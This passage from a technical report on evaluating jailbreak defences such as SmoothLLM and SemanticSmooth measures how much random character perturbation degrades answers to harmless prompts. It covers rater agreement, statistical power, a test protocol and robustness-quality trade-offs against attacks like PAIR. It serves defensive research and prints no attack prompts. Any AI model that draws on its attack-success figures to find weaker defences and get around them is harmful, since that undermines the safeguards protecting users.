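*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) told raters to imagine that they were the chatbot's user and to judge the responses, not the prompt. An evaluator can give similar instructions. The study also barred people who had checked responses for errors from giving overall scores, so that one task would not influence the other. With enough raters, an evaluator could likewise have different people rate fidelity and usefulness.

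Raters should not know that the study concerns perturbed prompts, or they may look for signs of confusion. An answer that opens with "Your message seems to contain typos" reveals that its prompt was perturbed. The evaluator should leave such remarks in and report the results with and without the answer pairs that contain them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance. In this invented example, raters A and B compared the same 100 pairs of answers, and the evaluator then looked up which prompt produced each answer.

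| | B: clean better | B: tie | B: perturbed better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean better | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| A: tie | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| A: perturbed better | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 30 + 24 + 10 = 64 pairs, so the observed agreement is p_o = 0.64. If each had kept the same totals but chosen at random, they would have agreed on a share p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Kappa is

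κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.64 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.44.

Only 4 of the 36 disagreements are between opposite preferences. The other 32 are between a tie and a preference, but unweighted kappa penalises both kinds equally.

Raters usually agree less on matters of taste. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), software engineers rated perturbed programming prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.52 for whether the prompt had kept its meaning and 0.36 for how natural it looked. Raters of answers will probably agree less on usefulness than on fidelity, because usefulness is more a matter of taste.

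Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers get the same label, which will happen with fidelity scores at low perturbation rates. Suppose both raters call 90 of 100 answers faithful, both call 2 unfaithful, and they split on the other 8, four each way. They agree on 92%, but kappa is only 0.29, because two raters who each choose "faithful" 94% of the time would agree on 89% by chance. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, as 2π(1 − π) for two labels, where π is the average share of one label. In this example, AC1 is 0.91. *Who's Asking?* (2025) used AC1 because it handles lopsided labels better. But AC1 is high here even though the raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them called unfaithful. Evaluators should therefore publish the table of counts along with either statistic.

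### Checking a model judge against people

To estimate how far to trust the judge, an evaluator can have three people rate each pair in a random subset. The evaluator then has the judge score the same pairs and computes kappa between its verdicts and the majority verdicts of the people. This kappa should be compared with the agreement among the people themselves. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.44 with each other, a judge that reaches 0.40 with each of them agrees with them almost as much as they agree with each other.

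A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still favour one side when it errs. Suppose it prefers the perturbed prompt's answer in 45% of 805 pairs. People also rated 200 of these pairs, and on those the judge prefers that answer 46% of the time and people prefer it 40% of the time. Subtracting this gap of six percentage points from 45% gives a corrected win rate of 39%. If the judge and the people disagreed on 40 of the 200 pairs, the gap has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 3.1 points, so part of it may be chance.

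A check of a model judge against human raters has to use the same kind of task as the test. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students labelled answers as correct or incorrect under 12 prompt templates, and their majority verdicts agreed strongly with those of a model judge. Each student worked for about six hours, and together they produced 10,800 labels, or about one every six seconds per student. That pace is feasible when the rater only has to compare an answer with a known solution, but not when the rater has to read two letters. Agreement can also be much weaker on a more subjective question. In *Who's Asking?*, three people and GPT-4.1 judged how human-like simulated questions were, and the model matched the human majority in 70% of cases.

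### What people have rated so far

None of the papers examined had people rate answers to harmless prompts with random character changes, though a study outside this group may have. Several used human raters for other purposes.

Some raters judged the perturbed text itself. Zhao and colleagues asked raters how natural the typing errors looked, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* asked raters about the prompts, not the programs that models wrote from them. For *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), annotators tried to answer questions from altered reading passages. A similar check would help with the competence standard. People who have not seen the clean prompt could restate the request from the perturbed one, which would show whether the model had enough information.

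Ji and colleagues used human raters in their study of SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewrites prompts. The raters saw two rewritten attack instructions and one response, and chose the instruction that had produced it. They were right 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of rewriting, but this does not measure the quality of answers to harmless requests. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people rated the feedback that models gave on flawed stories, but the flaws were deliberate rather than random.

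Two studies come closer. The first, *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2024), put typing errors into AlpacaEval prompts and had GPT-4 compare the answers with reference answers. It reports a correlation of 0.68 between this automatic score and human annotation. However, it used attack tools to make about one error for every ten words, then checked by hand that the prompts kept their meaning. Random perturbation also produces prompts that would fail such a check.

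In *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested three chatbots on medical questions in Chinese. Five licensed doctors scored the main set of answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. For a separate robustness test, the researchers reworded questions to include spelling errors. The answers were sorted into those that kept their meaning, those that changed but remained medically sound, and those that contained a medical error. These categories distinguish a change in meaning from a loss of quality, but the paper does not say who assigned them. Every percentage in the robustness results is a multiple of five, which suggests that each condition had very few answers.

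In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to medical questions at several rates. They scored the written answers only by their similarity to reference answers, without human ratings.

### Four sources of randomness

If an evaluator repeats a whole test from the beginning, the result will differ for four reasons.

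| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | The set happens to contain many requests with dates | More prompts |
| Perturbation draw | One copy loses the word "not", another loses a comma | More draws or more prompts |
| Sampling of the answer | The model happens to write a weak opening | More answers or more prompts |
| Noise in the judge | The same pair gets a different verdict the second time | More verdicts or more prompts |

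Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance of repeated answers to one question. The same split works here. With n prompts, K draws of each, one new answer per draw and one verdict per answer, the variance of the average score is

variance = (V_between + V_within / K) / n.

V_between measures how much the prompts differ in their true average scores. V_within combines the other three sources, which make scores vary for a single prompt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

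The formula leaves out the judge's consistent preferences, such as favoring long answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding more prompts cannot remove this error. In simulations, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that error margins that ignore the choice of judge and judging prompt become less reliable as the test grows. A larger test narrows the margin around a value that may be wrong. The remedy is to add a second judge or compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

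Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness from answers, unless the deployed system also runs at zero. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Averaging many answers per question reduces the variance between questions to 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance is 1/4 however many times it answers.

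### Comparing prompt by prompt

Some prompts are harder than others, whether clean or perturbed. If the evaluator subtracts the clean score from the perturbed score for each prompt and averages the differences, much of this variation cancels out. For clean scores C and perturbed scores P,

Var(P − C) = Var(P) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(P, C).

The covariance is positive if the same prompts tend to score well in both conditions. Suppose raters score answers out of 10, the standard deviation is 2 points in each condition, and the correlation between conditions is 0.6. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference in mean score is 0.20 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing and 0.13 if the evaluator accounts for it. An evaluator who used different prompts for the two conditions would need 500 in each to get a standard error of 0.13.

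Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works through a similar case with 164 programming problems. A difference between two typical models has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, and about 8 with pairing. If the evaluator also averages the scores of many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

### How many prompts

A win rate is already a comparison within prompts, since the judge sees two answers to the same request. With one comparison per prompt and no ties, its standard error is √(w(1 − w)/n), where w is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. The table shows this error in percentage points, for win rates near 50%, on the AlpacaEval subset of Ji and colleagues, IFEval and the full AlpacaEval set. The last column shows the true loss, also in percentage points, that a test with that many prompts would detect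 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

| Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 9.9 |
| 541 | 2.1 | ±4.2 | 6.0 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |

Halving the detectable loss takes four times as many prompts. Ties counted as half a win reduce the standard error, which falls to 3.0 points for 200 prompts if 30% of the comparisons are ties. Results for a single type of task are much less certain. A type that makes up 5% of a 200-prompt set has only ten prompts, so its win rate has a standard error of about 16 points.

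A result that is not significant is therefore weak evidence that a defence is harmless. A win rate of 47% on 200 prompts is compatible with no loss and with a loss of nearly ten points. To show that a loss is small, the evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable loss before the test and check that every loss within the margin of error is below that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind.

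### Five draws are not five prompts

Five perturbed copies of one prompt share its difficulty, length and exact details. If the request is easy, all five will probably get good answers. Treating the five results as if they came from separate prompts makes the test look more precise than it is. Miller reports that the standard error on MGSM, a test in which each mathematics question appears in many languages, was 0.86 points when he treated all the versions as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the versions of each question.

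The next table applies the variance formula to a win rate of 50% on 200 prompts. In the first case, the true win rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points, so V_between is 0.04 and V_within is 0.21. In the second, the standard deviation is 40 points, so V_between is 0.16 and V_within is 0.09.

| Calculation | Standard error, similar prompts | Standard error, very different prompts |
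|---|---|---|
| One draw per prompt | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Five draws per prompt | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited draws per prompt | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Five draws, wrongly treated as 1,000 prompts | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Using five draws per prompt divides V_within by five but leaves V_between unchanged, so it helps much less when the prompts differ greatly. With one draw of each of 1,000 different prompts, the true standard error would be 1.6 points in both cases. When new prompts are available, they therefore improve the estimate of the average score more than new draws do.

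These figures assume a new clean answer for every comparison. If all five perturbed answers are compared with the same clean answer and it happens to be excellent, they may all lose, and averaging over the draws will not remove the effect of that one clean answer.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get a margin of error that respects the grouping:

1. Pick n prompts at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
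2. For each prompt picked, keep all its draws, answers and verdicts together. A prompt picked twice counts twice.
3. Compute the win rate for this new collection.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the 95% interval.

*IBBench-Light* (2026) used this method with 20,000 repetitions, always keeping the 12 variants of a task together. It had only 12 base tasks, and more repetitions cannot make up for so few. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since averaging each prompt's draws and applying the usual standard-error formula to those averages gives nearly the same result. The bootstrap is more useful for complicated statistics, such as a ratio of two losses.

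### The average, the spread and the worst draw

Repeated draws are still worth making, because a single draw per prompt cannot show how much the quality of a user's answer depends on chance. Suppose five answers to one prompt all score 7 out of 10, and five answers to another score 9, 9, 8, 8 and 1. Both sets average 7, but one answer to the second prompt is almost useless.

The average quality of the answers matters most to an operator who serves many people and to a user who sends many low-stakes requests. SmoothLLM picks its response at random, so its users get this average over many harmless requests.

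The spread matters to people who expect consistency. A user who sends the same request twice may get a good answer and then a poor one, and two employees who ask about the same company policy may get different advice.

The worst draw matters when one failure is expensive and nobody checks the answer, for example when a program sends payment reminders automatically. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compares worst and average scores using ten paraphrases of each prompt in a small version of AlpacaEval. ChatGPT's average score was 20.0, but it was 5.4 on the worst paraphrase of each prompt and 39.9 on the best. Random character changes may produce a different range.

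The worst score among several answers tends to fall as more answers are drawn, so it means little without the number of draws and a baseline. If a model answers an unperturbed prompt well 90% of the time, at least one of five answers will be poor in 41% of cases. If perturbation lowers the rate to 80%, that figure rises to 67%, and only the 26-point increase is due to the perturbation.

### A small protocol

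This example tests one setting, swap at q = 5%, on a general chatbot.

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the main measure and the largest acceptable loss. Here the measure is the win rate against clean answers, and it must not fall below 40%.
2. Select 200 prompts that match the system's real use, and store the clean text separately from the perturbed copies.
3. For each prompt, generate ten answers to the clean version and one answer to each of five perturbed copies, using the deployed system's temperature. This produces 3,000 answers.
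4. Set aside five of the ten clean answers as references. Pair each reference with one perturbed answer (a test pair) and with one of the remaining clean answers (a control pair). This produces 1,000 pairs of each kind.
5. Show the model judge the clean prompt and each pair in both orders, allowing ties. Label refusals, clarifying questions and remarks about typos in all the answers.
6. Have three people rate 100 test pairs and 50 control pairs, each from a different prompt, on the two-question form. Compare their agreement with one another to their agreement with the judge. At three minutes per pair, this takes about 22 hours of reading.
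7. Check the control pairs first. Their win rate should be close to 50%. A clear departure points to an error in the procedure, such as different settings for the two groups of clean answers.
8. Compute the win rate for the test pairs, with an interval from a bootstrap that resamples prompts. Report fidelity, refusals, the spread and the worst of five for the perturbed answers beside the same figures for the control answers.
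9. Accept the setting only if the whole interval lies above 40%. An interval from 42% to 50% passes. An interval from 38% to 48% does not settle the matter, and the evaluator should add new prompts, not more draws of the old ones.

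## How much quality is lost in the experiments so far

When 10% of the characters in the prompts were changed, models from 2023 lost between about a quarter and two thirds of their score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check. Three papers report results for SmoothLLM on open-ended tasks, one by its developers and two by researchers who used it as a baseline for their own defences. Evidence on newer models comes mainly from studies of typing errors, which tend to reduce quality less than random characters do.

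### The shape of the loss

Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with N = 10 on Vicuna and Llama 2 and plotted IFEval accuracy, both per prompt and per rule, against q. They describe accuracy as falling linearly with q. They call the trade-off manageable up to q = 5% and note that performance tends to degrade at large q.

If accuracy falls linearly with the perturbation rate q, each extra percentage point of q lowers accuracy by the same amount, even at low rates, and halving q halves the loss. If the curve were flat at first, an operator could perturb prompts up to the end of the flat stretch without losing accuracy.

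At low swap rates, it is plausible that the score falls in a nearly straight line. If a condition depends on k characters, the chance that swap hits at least one of them at rate q is about 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is close to kq while kq is small. For k = 4, the chance is 19% at q = 5% and 34% at q = 10%. The decline has to level off eventually, because some answers pass IFEval's checks even when the prompt is unreadable.

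### Three models at q = 10%

Ji and colleagues published actual values for all three types of perturbation. Their appendix gives settings only for swap (q = 10% and N = 10), but the insert and patch results presumably use the same ones. The IFEval scores in the table are loose prompt-level accuracy. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the answers to 200 prompts with those from text-davinci-003. The last column gives the drop in the log-odds of the win rate from that of the same model without a defence.

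| Model | Perturbation | IFEval | AlpacaEval win rate | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | None | 46.8% | 86.9% | |
| | Swap | 18.7% | 58.7% | 1.5 |
| | Insert | 23.6% | 73.1% | 0.9 |
| | Patch | 29.2% | 70.1% | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 44.7% | 90.4% | |
| | Swap | 14.3% | 67.9% | 1.5 |
| | Insert | 23.1% | 79.5% | 0.9 |
| | Patch | 25.8% | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 60.8% | 92.7% | |
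| | Swap | 38.3% | 77.6% | 1.3 |
| | Insert | 44.7% | 84.7% | 0.8 |
| | Patch | 43.3% | 80.2% | 1.1 |

SmoothLLM returns the text of one response, so these scores should be close to those for a single perturbed prompt.

Swap gave the lowest score for every model on both tests. It lowered IFEval scores by 60% for Vicuna, 68% for Llama 2 and 37% for GPT-3.5. This fits how the perturbations work, since swap damages many more words than patch and, unlike insert, removes characters.

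The ranking of insert and patch is less certain. All three models did better with insert on AlpacaEval, while Vicuna and Llama 2 did better with patch on IFEval. This may be because an IFEval condition often depends on a few exact words, which a patch usually misses, while the general requests in AlpacaEval usually remain readable after insertions. However, the gaps on AlpacaEval are only 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points, and with 200 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 70% has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

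The IFEval results may understate the damage, because answers that ignore the request may still pass some prompts. If such answers pass 10% of the prompts, then 34.7 of the 44.7 points that Llama 2 scored without the defense required reading the prompt. With swap perturbations it scored 14.3, which leaves 4.3 of those 34.7 points, or 12%.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the loss at lower rates. Vicuna lost 28.1 points on IFEval with swap at q = 10%. If the loss grows in proportion to q, it is about 14 points at q = 5% and 6 points at q = 2%. At that pace accuracy would reach zero at q = 17%, so the real curve must flatten before then. If it has already begun to flatten by q = 10%, the loss at 5% is more than 14 points. Whether that is manageable for an operator depends on how often users' requests contain exact conditions.

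The choice of q = 10% also makes these results look harsher, since it is twice the rate that SmoothLLM's developers call manageable. Researchers testing a rival defence have little reason to look for the baseline's best setting, but Alexander Robey, the first author of the SmoothLLM paper, is also one of the three lead authors of the study by Ji and colleagues.

### Two AlpacaEval results for the same model

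Hase and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B, using swap with q = 10% and N = 10. Their AlpacaEval figures look much worse.

| | Ji and colleagues | Hase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200, with 40 from each of five collections | All 805 |
| Reference answers | text-davinci-003 | Stored answers from Vicuna-13B |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Length control | No | Yes |
| Win rate, no defence | 86.9% | 61.5% |
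| Win rate, SmoothLLM | 58.7% | 27.8% |
| Drop in percentage points | 28.2 | 33.7 |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The reference answers probably account for most of the difference, because Vicuna beats text-davinci-003 far more easily than it beats its own stored answers. The change of judge, the choice of prompts and length control could each raise or lower the results.

Log-odds offer a way to compare the losses despite the different references. Suppose an answer has quality a, the reference answer has quality b, and the chance that the judge prefers the tested answer is logistic(a − b). The log-odds of the win rate are then a − b. Subtracting the value for perturbed prompts from the value for clean prompts gives

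(a_clean − b) − (a_perturbed − b) = a_clean − a_perturbed,

so the reference answer cancels out. For Ji and colleagues, the log-odds fall from 1.89 to 0.35, a drop of 1.54. For Hase and colleagues, they fall from 0.47 to −0.95, a drop of 1.42.

Under the same assumption, these drops imply that Vicuna's answer to a perturbed prompt would beat its own answer to the clean prompt in only 18% or 19% of comparisons. With insert and patch perturbations, it would win 29% and 26%.

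### How far the two studies agree

The close match in log-odds is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of sampling error. If we treat the two win rates in each study as independent, the 95% margin is about ±0.5 for the drop of 1.54 and ±0.2 for the drop of 1.42. The true drops could be equal or differ by about 0.6.

The calculation also assumes that perturbation makes all answers somewhat worse. If it instead left some answers intact and made the rest so bad that they lost to any reference, both win rates should fall by the same proportion. But the win rate fell by 32% in the study that used text-davinci-003 as the reference and by 55% in the one that used Vicuna, so no single share of ruined answers fits both results. Perturbation probably ruins some answers and makes others only somewhat worse. An answer that misses one condition may still beat text-davinci-003 but lose to a good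 answer from Vicuna, the stronger reference, which would explain the larger drop against Vicuna.

IFEval allows a more direct comparison, because it involves no judge or reference answers. Both teams used the same 541 prompts and reported loose prompt-level accuracy. Without a defence, Vicuna scored 46.8% in one study and 47% in the other. With SmoothLLM, it scored 18.7% and 24%. The defended scores differ by about twice the standard error, so the gap could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. Differences in setup may be responsible. The two teams' undefended scores for Llama 2 7B also differ, at 44.7% and 38.3%.

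The studies therefore suggest that, with swap at q = 10%, Vicuna loses roughly half or more of its IFEval score and does much worse on AlpacaEval, but they do not establish the exact size of either loss. Hase and colleagues reported no quality scores for Llama 2 with SmoothLLM, so nobody has confirmed that model's values in the first table.

Their paper also reports results for a defence labelled "Char-Perturb", which reduced Vicuna's answer quality less than SmoothLLM did. This defence uses perturbed prompts only for the first 20 tokens of the answer, and the model then continues from the clean prompt. The results are therefore not a second test of plain character noise, although readers could mistake them for one.

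The system prompt may also affect the loss of quality. Hase and colleagues print a system prompt for Llama 2 that includes an instruction to explain why a question makes no sense, or is "not factually coherent", instead of giving an incorrect answer. In Robey and colleagues' example for the incoherency threshold, Llama 2's output said that the user's statement was "not factually coherent". The instruction may therefore cause some of these responses to perturbed prompts. An evaluator could test this by removing the instruction and counting the responses again.

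### Typing errors on newer models

Liu and colleagues provide the most recent results on open-ended tasks. They added human-like typing errors to prompts for ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models. Their highest rate was 0.7 typos per word, or about 12% of characters if we assume five-letter words separated by spaces. This is similar to the damage SmoothLLM does at q = 10%.

The table gives the scores for clean prompts and for prompts with typing errors at this rate. GPT-4o judged the answers for MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm. AlpacaFarm scores are win rates against an example answer supplied with the test.

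| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.40 → 4.18 | 78.4% → 52.9% | 92.2% → 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.11 → 3.87 | 74.7% → 55.5% | 79.2% → 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.66 → 3.14 | 56.7% → 43.4% | 44.7% → 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.54 → 3.07 | 56.0% → 37.7% | 67.9% → 56.4% |

On AlpacaFarm, the drops are between 0.1 and 0.5 in log-odds, much smaller than the drop of about 1.5 for Vicuna with swap. ChatGPT-5.2's drop is too small to distinguish from chance, because even with 805 prompts, a win rate near 92% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

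Losses are much larger on IFEval. ChatGPT-5.2 lost a third of its score, close to the 37% that GPT-3.5 lost with swap at q = 10%. These similar losses do not show that the two models are equally robust, because the prompts for ChatGPT-5.2 contained only keyboard-like errors, which left numbers intact.

How much the kind of error matters is clear from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who built the typing-error program. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, keyboard-like errors and random errors at the same rate in four languages:

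| Typos per word | Mathematics, keyboard-like | Mathematics, random | Translation, keyboard-like | Translation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| 0.4 | 42.7 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| 0.7 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 29.7 | 24.2 |

At the highest rate, the model solved about three times as many mathematics problems with keyboard-like errors as with random ones. Random errors may have changed the numbers in the problems, which could explain part of this gap. But translation, the only task in the study that requires ordinary written text, also suffered more from random errors at that rate. SmoothLLM would therefore probably reduce answer quality more than Liu and colleagues measured in the same models, although the evidence for this comes from one small model.

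We also can't infer much about ordinary typists from their highest rate. The uncorrected error rate of 2.3% in the study of mobile typing corresponds to about 0.14 typos per word. At 0.1 typos per word, ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 85.7% to 84.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 83.6% to 81.6%.

Llama 3 8B's 10.5-point loss at this rate is doubtful for two reasons. Its clean score of 69.2% is identical to Qwen2.5-7B's, and the same rate of typos lowered its score by only about one point when the questions already imitated second-language English. A copying error in the clean score would explain both.

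### Errors on top of second-language English

A smoothing defence adds its errors to whatever the user wrote, and many users write in a second language. Liu and colleagues rewrote prompts to imitate beginners from eight language backgrounds and tested them with and without typing errors. To find out whether the two problems compound, they calculated

δ = (loss from second-language English + loss from typos) − loss from both together.

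A negative δ means that the combination costs more than the sum of the separate losses.

For ChatGPT-5.2, second-language English alone lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.47 points, about twice as much as the highest rate of typos did. The average δ was −0.21, so the loss from combining the two was larger than the sum of the separate losses. On IFEval, typos lowered all four models' scores more than second-language English did. ChatGPT-5.2's average δ there was +0.08, so its combined loss was about eight percentage points smaller than the sum.

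Results for standard English can thus overstate or understate the loss for other users. An evaluator whose users often write in a second language should include their prompts in the test, because measuring the effects of language and perturbation separately and then adding them may give the wrong answer.

The loss also depends on the language of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that 0.1 typos per word lowered Qwen3's average score over several tasks by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma 3's average score rose by 2.0% in English, probably by chance, and fell by 11.9% in Russian. The SmoothLLM experiments on IFEval and AlpacaEval used almost entirely English prompts, so they may understate the losses for users of other languages.

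### Which tasks suffer most

Typos reduce accuracy more on tasks that depend on exact details or several steps of reasoning than on tasks where the general meaning is enough. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3's accuracy at judging the logical relation between two sentences hardly changed at 0.1 typos per word. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate. Accuracy also generally declined as typos increased on multilingual versions of AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

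The open-ended tests differ in a similar way. At 0.7 typos per word, the four models in the table lost between 5% and 14% of their MT-Bench scores, but between 23% and 33% of their IFEval scores. IFEval gives no credit for a broken rule, while an MT-Bench judge can still give most of the marks to an answer that breaks one. For example, if a typo changes a required keyword from "marten" to "martin", the model may use the wrong word in an otherwise excellent answer.

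This difference matters when researchers use a broad test such as AlpacaEval to justify a defence, because answers can lose little quality on that test and still lose a lot on requests that contain exact conditions. A large loss on IFEval also does not show that most general advice would become useless.

### Whether larger models lose less

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their score to typos. Zhao and colleagues report the relative losses for instruction-tuned models at 0.1 typos per word, averaged over tasks and languages. The figures in brackets in the table are losses in points, calculated from their scores.

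| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a steadily smaller share of their scores, but the largest model in each family lost about as many points as the smallest. The share fell mainly because the larger models started with higher scores. The smallest models also had less room to fall, because guessing alone earns some of the points on multiple-choice tasks. Neither measure is therefore enough to establish that size itself protects a model, and in Qwen neither one changes steadily with size.

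Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text, but the loss from typos was often as large as before or larger. On school mathematics, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% at 0.4 typos per word. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not make the models more robust to typos.

On open-ended tasks, whether stronger models lose less quality depends on the test. On MT-Bench, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 5% and 6%, while the two small models lost 13% and 14%. On IFEval, the two stronger models lost 33% and 26%, and the small ones lost 23% and 33%. One explanation is that stronger models are better at working out the general meaning of a damaged prompt, but cannot restore a detail that can't be inferred from the remaining text.

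The older results only partly fit this pattern. Of the three models Ji and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 had the highest undefended scores and kept the largest share of its IFEval score. On AlpacaEval, its loss with swap was about half of Vicuna's in percentage points but nearly as large in log-odds. The loss probably looks smaller than it was because the reference answers were weak.

### Missing measurements

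None of these studies tested a model released after 2023 on open-ended tasks with uniformly random character changes. The typing-error studies include models as recent as ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the frontier models released since. Newer models may handle random characters much better than Vicuna did, but the IFEval results for ChatGPT-5.2 are a reason not to assume that the loss has disappeared.

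Other studies of damaged prompts are related but do not fill this gap. For example, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, deleted or replaced 5% to 15% of the words in prompts for two small Llama models, then used GPT-5 to check the written answers for invented facts. Their results cannot replace a test of character changes, because deleting a whole word removes information that a misspelled word may still convey.

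Better data is also needed on low perturbation rates. The AlpacaEval results for SmoothLLM are all at q = 10%, although its developers consider the trade-off manageable only up to 5%. Their IFEval curves cover lower rates, but only for Vicuna and Llama 2.

An evaluator can estimate the loss on a current model from single perturbed copies, without running all N. A first test could use one answer to each clean IFEval prompt and one to a perturbed copy at each of q = 2%, 5% and 10%, which would require only 2,164 answers and no judge. This would not measure how the vote affects needless refusals, which the evaluator could check separately on a smaller set of prompts.

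## Weighing answer quality against robustness

A defence that lowers answer quality is worth using only if it stops enough attacks and no other defence stops as many with a smaller loss of quality. To judge this, an evaluator needs to measure both answer quality on harmless prompts and the attack success rate for every defence.

### Trade-off curves

To draw a trade-off curve, the evaluator runs one defence at several settings, for example SmoothLLM at q = 0%, 2%, 5% and 10% with N = 10. The evaluator then plots each setting as a point, with attack success rate on the horizontal axis and answer quality on the vertical axis, and joins the points with a line. The best results are in the top left corner, where quality is high and few attacks succeed.

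One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. A defence dominates a rival if, for every point on the rival's curve, some point on the defence's curve dominates it. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much robustness the operator needs.

The table shows one point for each of seven options, from Ji and colleagues' tests of Vicuna-13B. The attack, PAIR, is written in readable prose.

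| Option | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, insert | 56% | 73.1% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 54% | 70.1% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 46% | 58.7% |
| One paraphrase of the prompt | 36% | 72.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, best version | 20% | 84.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 62.8% |

SemanticSmooth, which rewrites prompts, dominates the paraphrase defense and all three forms of SmoothLLM (insert, swap and patch). Erase-and-check, which looks for harmful content in shortened versions of the prompt, stops more attacks than SemanticSmooth but gives worse answers, so neither dominates the other. Erase-and-check also dominates swap here, but not on Llama 2, where its win rate was 56.4% and swap's was 67.9%. Each success rate comes from only 50 attack prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the gap between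 insert and patch could easily be due to chance.

Comparing methods at one setting each can be unfair to a defence whose setting is stronger than the attack requires. Hase and colleagues ran SmoothLLM only at its default setting of q = 10% and N = 10, but they varied the noise in a related character-noise defence. Against one attack on Llama 2, 2% noise was enough for that defence to cut the success rate from 69% to zero, with little change in the win rate (50.5% against 51%), so raising the noise to 10% would have given no further protection against this attack.

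Answer quality and attack success rate must also be measured at the same setting. For some of their figures, Robey and colleagues tried several combinations of N and q, with q up to 20%, and plotted the attack success rate of the best one. A reader who pairs that rate with the quality measured at q = 5% may be describing a defence that nobody has tested.

### The formula for defence success

SmoothLLM returns an acceptable response if at least half of the N responses are acceptable, since a tie doesn't count as a majority for "objectionable". Robey and colleagues call the probability of this outcome the defence success probability, or DSP. If α is the probability that one perturbed copy of an attack prompt leads to an acceptable response, then

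DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

With N = 10 and α = 0.8, the defence fails only if four or fewer of the ten responses are acceptable. The probability of exactly four is 0.55%, of exactly three 0.08%, and of two or fewer less than 0.01%. These add up to 0.64%, so the DSP is about 99.4%.

| α | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
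|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Two copies do well because one acceptable response is enough for a tie. With more copies, the vote amplifies whatever most of them do, as it does with labels.

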